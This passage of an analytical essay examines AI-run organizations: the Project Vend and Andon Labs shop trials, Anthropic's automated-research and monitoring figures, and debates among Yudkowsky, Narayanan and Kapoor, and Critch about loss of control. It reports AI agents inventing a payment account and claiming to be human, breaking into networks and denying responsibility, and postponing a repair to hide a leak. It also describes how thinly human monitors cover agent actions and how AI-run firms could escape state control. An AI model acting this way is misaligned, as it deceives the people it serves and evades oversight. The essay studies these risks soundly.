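|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retires the model | Can continue on another model | Stops running | May shift with the new model |
| The company goes bankrupt | Ends | Continues to serve other customers | Ends if it was only in the company's instructions |
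| The owner rewrites the instructions | Continues | Continues | Changes, unless training instilled it |
| A rival buys the company | Becomes part of the rival | May continue | Depends on the buyer |

In human organizations, too, one part can last while another changes. Spain has been a monarchy, a republic, a dictatorship and a monarchy again within the past hundred years, and it was the same state throughout. But people who leave an organization seldom keep its goal intact. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its accountants did not go on pursuing its aims at the firms that hired them.

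A goal that came from a model's training would outlast any one company that used the model, but a goal that came only from one company's instructions would be easier to end, as long as nobody had kept a copy of the instructions.

Individual instances may be the shortest-lived of all. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story set in 2030, in which a swarm of AI agents improves a household's internet connection by breaking into nearby networks. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility. Their disappearance protects nobody, because the model they ran on is still available and investigators can no longer question them.

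## How much of an organization can AI run today?

By the end of 2026, AI was making most of the decisions in a few small shops, such as what to stock and what to charge, while people did physical work such as carrying boxes and opening the doors. At the leading AI companies, AI agents did a large and growing share of the research work, and people set its goals.

### The shop in the office fridge

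The best-documented trial is Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. An instance of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's office with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which warned Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

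The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It offered Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers, announced that it would stop offering discounts, and resumed them within days. One night it claimed to be human, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

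Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a better-run business. Claudius now ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for an item. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. Anthropic also gave it two AI colleagues, Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and opened vending machines in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, though the shop could not yet reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. The sums were small. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

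Anthropic helped Claudius most by making it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. Cash, the chief executive, was much less useful. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled.

Some mistakes risked breaking the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic's staff were teasing the system, but reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further with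 a machine of their own. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical shop on an upscale San Francisco street, managed by Luna, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna designed the logo, found painters online and instructed them by phone, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two.

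People kept the most important legal powers. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits, employed the two workers itself, guaranteed their pay and promised to step in when needed.

Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to find someone at the last minute. Later scheduling errors shut the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on the *New York Times*. Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale instead. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had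 written.

The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent is half of that and totals $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget. A reporter who visited in September found that the shop had no customers and was still losing money.

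Andon Labs put a second agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported success after two weeks. That is weak evidence that the café can cover its costs, because the period was short and news coverage of its AI manager may have drawn customers.

Andon Labs was involved in all these trials, and it gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, could see no purpose in Andon Market except marketing. The losses are also a poor guide to what AI could earn, because the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, and an owner who wanted profit would probably not have opened a boutique selling candles and books about superintelligence. The mistakes are better evidence, because an agent that forgets its own rules would forget them in a more sensible business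 too.

### Research agents and their supervisors

AI looks far more capable in developers' measurements than it does in the shops. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

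Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It reached AL5 in none of the work that Anthropic measured. Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The 26 per cent figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions, since the tasks it led may have been the least important ones.

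Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened, usually within seconds. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system read the records afterwards, picked out roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 a week to people. It picked out only one or two records in every thousand, so there must have been 50 to 100 million records a week, and people saw about one in every one to two million this way. The staff who set the tasks also saw results, but nobody could have followed most of what the agents did.

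OpenAI is also trying to automate research. It says it is "making strong progress" towards its target of an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is the company's own assessment, not a measurement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also noted, in an early September post on the subject, that it had paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face.

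METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff, and reported on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the gain, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express.

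A twelvefold gain for the staff is compatible with a twofold gain for the company because, by Amdahl's law, speeding up about 55 per cent of a process 12-fold doubles the speed of the whole. But the staff estimated their own productivity in informal polls, and people are not good at judging how productive they are.

METR's report is the best outside evidence available, but outsiders can check little of it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details would help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said METR had found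 that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described three possible futures and places itself in the one where AI keeps making its staff more efficient but people still choose the direction. In that future, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. AI would do nearly all of such a company's work, while people would still make its largest decisions.

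Organizations may also hand some decisions to AI. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon, even though its own had failed. It reasoned that an AI doesn't have to be perfect to be adopted, and in some cases only has to match human performance at a lower cost.

### Which of the six limits have loosened?

AI has reduced the need for staff in work done on a computer, but hardly at all in other work. Luna needed two people because it could not unlock a door, and Claudius depended on Andon Labs to fill its fridge. In AI research, a manager can already give agents thousands of tasks that would once have needed willing engineers. But people still work in AI research, and some of them object. Ghaffary mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Claudius also refused orders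 for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but its owner could have changed that.

All of these businesses still share a fate with people, since their owners are people who live with the results and none of the businesses could run without people. But the AI managers already have nothing at stake. The $13,000 that Luna's shop lost was Andon Labs' money. The AI shopkeepers did not behave as critics of corporations would predict, since they gave a great deal away and overcharged nobody by much. Anthropic blames their training to be helpful, which it says made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. They were misaligned with their owners in favour of their customers. Their behaviour is not evidence about whether AI managers would harm strangers, because neither shop had much chance to do so.

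Internal division is weaker among copies of the same model. Anthropic found that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect of two agents built on the same model, and neither saw anything wrong with the onions. Clothius, which had a separate job, was a more successful colleague. Agents with different roles do disagree, but the disagreement seldom stops anything, as Shen and colleagues' consultancies and the attack on Hugging Face showed with more serious consequences.

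Current AI systems have advanced furthest in speed, but only in work that doesn't have to wait for a person. The translation of Bun took 11 days, and Anthropic's monitors allow or block an action in seconds. In other work, people are now the slow step. The Decoder reports that human code review is the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A manager that thinks quickly also doesn't help a shop that has no customers.

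The law still applies in full to these organizations. Each had an ordinary company behind it that signed the contracts, employed the workers and could be sued. The agents broke rules or nearly did, out of ignorance, and people who happened to know the law corrected them. Without someone to correct it, an organization would have gone ahead with the onion contract. None of the trials tested what a court could do about an AI-run business with no identifiable owner.

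Mortality is harder to judge from businesses that are less than two years old and whose owners decide whether losses will close them. Anthropic kept Claudius going through its losses, and Andon Labs has done the same for Luna. Project Vend does support the claim that a business can outlast the AI model managing it. Anthropic moved the shop from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5 within a year, and the shop did better under the newer models. Each time, people chose the new model and rewrote the instructions.

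## Is the danger different in kind once several of these limits are gone?

An organization that escapes one of the six limits usually still faces the others. A company whose staff never refuse an order, for example, can still lose a lawsuit. AI-run organizations might escape several limits at once, in which case the record of human companies and states might be a poor guide to the danger.

Three tests can help to separate a new kind of danger from a larger version of a familiar one:

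1. Can the organization do things that no human organization could do, however much time and money it had?
2. If people came to regret the result, could they undo it?
3. Could the organization carry on without people?

Speed alone does not pass the first test. AI translated Bun in 11 days, but human engineers could have done it in about a year. Copying a whole company overnight, along with everything its staff know, would pass. When the American government built nuclear weapons in 1945, it gained a power that no organization had before, so a new power can be very dangerous and still leave people able to control it.

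The second test is whether people keep the power to change course. Permanent harm alone is not enough, since human organizations have already caused it. Commercial hunters helped wipe out the passenger pigeon, the last of which died in 1914. Children harmed by leaded petrol did not get their health back, but governments could still remove the lead.

No human organization has passed the third test. If an organization passed both the second and the third, people could not reverse what it had done or wait for it to collapse.

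### Checks that depend on the same people

A toy calculation shows how much several limits can do together. Suppose five independent checks stand between a company and a harmful act, and each lets half of harmful acts through. Then (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, get past all five. If the company escapes three of the checks, (1/2)², or 25 per cent, get through. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

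Real checks are not independent. Some acts get past every check for the same reason. Volkswagen's software, for example, deceived regulators, customers and most of the company's own workers. Suppose that one harmful act in ten is so well hidden that no check ever stops it, and that each check still lets half of all acts through. About 12 per cent then get past five checks and 28 per cent get past two. Losing three checks does less damage than it would if the checks were independent, because the original five stopped fewer acts than five independent checks would have.

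The checks also depend on the same people, the human staff. They work slowly enough that a regulator has time to find out what they are doing. Some object inside the company, and some later testify in court. Replacing them with AI removes some checks and weakens others. Suppose the five checks are staff who refuse, colleagues who object, a regulator, a court, and owners who would suffer from the harm. Without human staff, the first two stop nothing. The regulator and the court have no witnesses, so suppose each lets through 80 per cent of harmful acts instead of half. The owners still stop half. The share that gets through is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32 per cent.

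| Assumption | Share getting through before | Share getting through after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, company escapes three | 3% | 25% |
| One act in ten escapes every check, company escapes three | 12% | 28% |
| Company replaces its staff, and other checks depended on them | 3% | 32% |

The company made only one change in the last row. If the checks had been independent, losing the staff's refusals would have let about 6 per cent through.

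AI can also add checks. An AI-run company could keep a complete record of every instruction, which would be better evidence than an employee's memory if a court could obtain it. Anthropic's automatic monitors already check far more actions than human supervisors could. But the company's owner controls these checks unless the law says otherwise, and an owner with something to hide could switch them off.

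Replacing staff with AI would also help businesses that people are reluctant to work for. Kulveit and colleagues point out that socially harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers.

If more harmful acts get through but people can repair the damage, the difference is still one of degree. The increase is more serious for acts that nobody can undo. If companies attempt 20 such acts and each has a 3 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 per cent. If each has a 25 per cent chance, the figure is more than 99 per cent.

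### How capable would the AI have to be?

Yudkowsky thinks the differences between companies and a superintelligence, taken together, make the corporate precedent irrelevant. On Arbital, he writes that a company is surrounded by other companies of its own size, larger alliances of companies, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners. The people in these groups are at least as clever as the company's own, so it has to bargain with them.

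He thinks a paperclip-making superintelligence could start with few resources and soon stop needing to bargain. It might design its own organisms, build tiny machines or become extremely good at manipulating people. Trading partners who expect to meet again usually have a reason to treat each other fairly, but an AI that could take its partner apart for materials would have no such reason. It might also use tactics that no human has imagined. Such an AI would pass all three tests.

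Most of this depends on the AI being far more capable than people. An organization made of 10,000 instances, each about as clever as a good employee, would have the advantages of speed and copying, but it probably could not invent a new kind of organism in secret. It would still need suppliers, customers and electricity, so Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker for the AI-run companies that may appear first.

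The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will ever reach the level Yudkowsky has in mind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They think people should worry more about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, than about intelligence. Because people have always gained power by using tools, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than those people.

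Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, but expect such a large advantage in relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because an AI that could persuade officials to do almost anything could get past most human checks. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count experiments in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity as evidence of such persuasion, since people often donate voluntarily.

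Scott Alexander disputed this for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of AI. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Alexander argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit of what is possible.

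Narayanan and Kapoor replied on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they had never considered human abilities fixed by biology, because people keep improving their tools and training. This is a fair reply as long as the person using the tools still contributes something. They concede that in chess, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. If running a company turns out to be like chess, people using AI to run one would have little to do except approve its recommendations.

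They also argued that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design. A company with better software still has to wait for a permit or a court's ruling. This argument is strong as long as humans control permits and courts. It is weaker for limits set by other companies, because they can automate too.

### A web of companies that nobody runs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how people could lose control without any single superintelligence. In one of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), software companies sell AI assistants that recommend business decisions. The story then goes like this:

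1. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Robots and software replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
3. Together these companies form a "production web" that can run without anything from companies outside it. They sell people large amounts of goods very cheaply.
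4. Human banks are too slow, so the companies use digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to follow what is happening.
5. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Lawyers can't show that anyone has suffered harm, because American competition law looks mainly at whether consumers are worse off.
6. People eventually agree that the companies are a threat, but by then they depend on them for basic needs, and the companies' sites are well defended.
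7. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In other versions of Critch's story, AI replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves and keep up. The ending is the same, because whoever automates next gains a competitive advantage. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and they end up at the same place no matter who leads at any given time. Retraining one company's AI, or closing that company, might similarly leave the rest of the web on the same course.

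He also imagines a version that takes only a couple of years, in which AI-run organizations give people free houses and food. Governments respond to a pandemic because people can see the harm, but in this story they are slow to act because nearly everyone is pleased.

Critch's production web passes the second and third tests, and it needs no AI as capable as Yudkowsky's machine. But competition alone does not fully explain how the scenario ends. An automated company that did what its shareholders wanted could produce as efficiently as the others, and its shareholders would want breathable air. Critch assumes that the companies' real goals are opaque, because training shaped them in the software's early years. He also assumes that nobody is responsible for the shared air and water. If neither assumption holds, the result is a highly automated economy that still benefits people.

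The story also depends on how quickly companies replace the people they deal with. A company that deals with human customers, suppliers and bankers needs those customers to have money, and has to work at a pace people can follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take decades, because companies must build products, reorganize their work and earn trust in less important tasks first. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. Andon Labs' shops support their view in one respect, since the AI managers still needed people to unlock the doors.

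Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to have strong reasons to automate quickly. An employer must pay a person at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and often pay payroll taxes, while AI systems carry few comparable costs. They also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. This would make automation harder to reverse, because a government that wanted to return to human staff might find too few people who could do the work.

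In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that complete automation is only one direction the technology could take. They think too much AI research now goes into replacing people, and that researchers could put more effort into tools that help teams of people. If this is right, governments and companies could choose to keep human counterparts. Critch would probably answer that a single company could not keep them for long if its rivals did not. In 2021 he suggested reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each AI system better goals.

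The danger could be of a new kind even if change is slow. The post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. Change is also gradual in Critch's first story, which ends in human extinction. Slower change would give people more chances to stop the process, but they might not use them.

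### Would states keep power of their own?

Arbel and colleagues expect the law to remain effective, even though they think that AI systems often develop bad goals and that nobody may ever fully solve this problem. In their proposal, an A-corp's AI managers would obey the law to avoid losing the company's assets.

This depends on a state that can find and take those assets. Critch's story about the banks shows how a state might lose that ability without anyone attacking it. Governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries offer looser rules, attract the companies and grow rich. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or fall behind. When citizens ask for the companies to be shut down, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

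Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have handled such races well in the past. Companies in the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear it. A more recent example is the self-driving car company Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. Regulators revoked its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a big reason it fell behind.

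They admit that social media went differently. A car company is easy to blame for a crash, but harm from a recommendation algorithm is very hard to prove, and regulators were slow. They also concede that an extremely large company might cause a catastrophe before its failures put it out of business, so they want to prevent such concentrations of power. They leave out military AI, which is a significant gap because an army that no longer needed soldiers could weaken the public's control over the state itself.

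Their confidence has changed somewhat. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods would have prevented that attack, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest enough in it.

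In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they had already argued that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before causing harm. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and repair damage, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. They acknowledge that the American government has done little of this and is not known for being good at it. Their forecast therefore depends on states becoming better at ordinary policymaking while AI improves.

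### One polluter, with and without staff

Suppose a chemical company stores its waste in a lagoon that starts to leak into a nearby town's drinking water. A new lining would cost $5 million. The figures in this example are invented.

In a company with human staff, a technician finds the leak and her manager tells her to keep quiet. About a dozen people know, and some of them live in the town. Companies have kept such secrets for decades, so this one may not come out soon. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that someone exposes the leak, so the average wait is five years. After that, regulators test the wells, the technician testifies, and a court makes the company repair the lagoon and pay for clean water.

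Suppose instead that AI runs the company and people own it. A sensor reports the leak to an AI manager, which compares the $5 million with the likely penalty and postpones the repair. A well-trained AI might have told the owners instead, and a human manager might have postponed the repair too. But now nobody in the town knows about the leak, so exposure depends on an outsider testing the wells. If that lowers the yearly chance of exposure to 5 per cent, the average wait is 20 years.

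If the waste reaches a deep layer of groundwater after ten years, nobody can clean it up. The human company's leak has an 11 per cent chance of staying secret that long (0.8¹⁰), compared with 60 per cent for the AI-run company's (0.95¹⁰). The loss of witnesses has made permanent damage more than five times as likely. But the government can still close the plant once it finds out, and it could find out much sooner if the law required the sensor to report directly to the regulator. The AI-run company might then have less chance of hiding the leak than the human one.

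Next suppose that the company's suppliers and customers are also AI-run, and that the region gets most of its food, electricity and tax revenue from companies like these. This time the sensor reports to the regulator, which proves the leak within a day. A court orders the company to close the plant.

| | Human staff | AI-run company in a human economy | AI-run company that the state depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
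| Who knows about the leak at first | About a dozen people | Perhaps only an AI manager | The AI manager and the regulator |
| How long until it comes out | Five years on average | 20 years, or a day if the sensor reports it | A day |
| What happens after the court's order | The company complies, or police close the plant | The company complies, or officials cut off its power | Officials may not dare to enforce the order |
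| What happens if the townspeople leave | The company loses staff and customers | It loses customers | It carries on |

The outcomes diverge in the third row. In the last column, the government knows about the leak and has the legal power to stop it, but closing the plant would interrupt supplies the region needs. If it closes the plant anyway, other AI-run companies can take over the orders and produce the same waste. Closing all of them would leave people without food and electricity. A government could avoid this by keeping enough human-run or publicly controlled suppliers, but it would have to pay for them while the automated companies were cheaper and seemed harmless.

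Governments already depend on some companies too much to let them fail. In October 2008 the US Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system, partly because a collapse of the large banks would have hurt everyone else. But the banks needed the government's money at least as badly as the government needed them, so it could attach conditions. The companies in the last column of the table would need only that the government not interfere with them.
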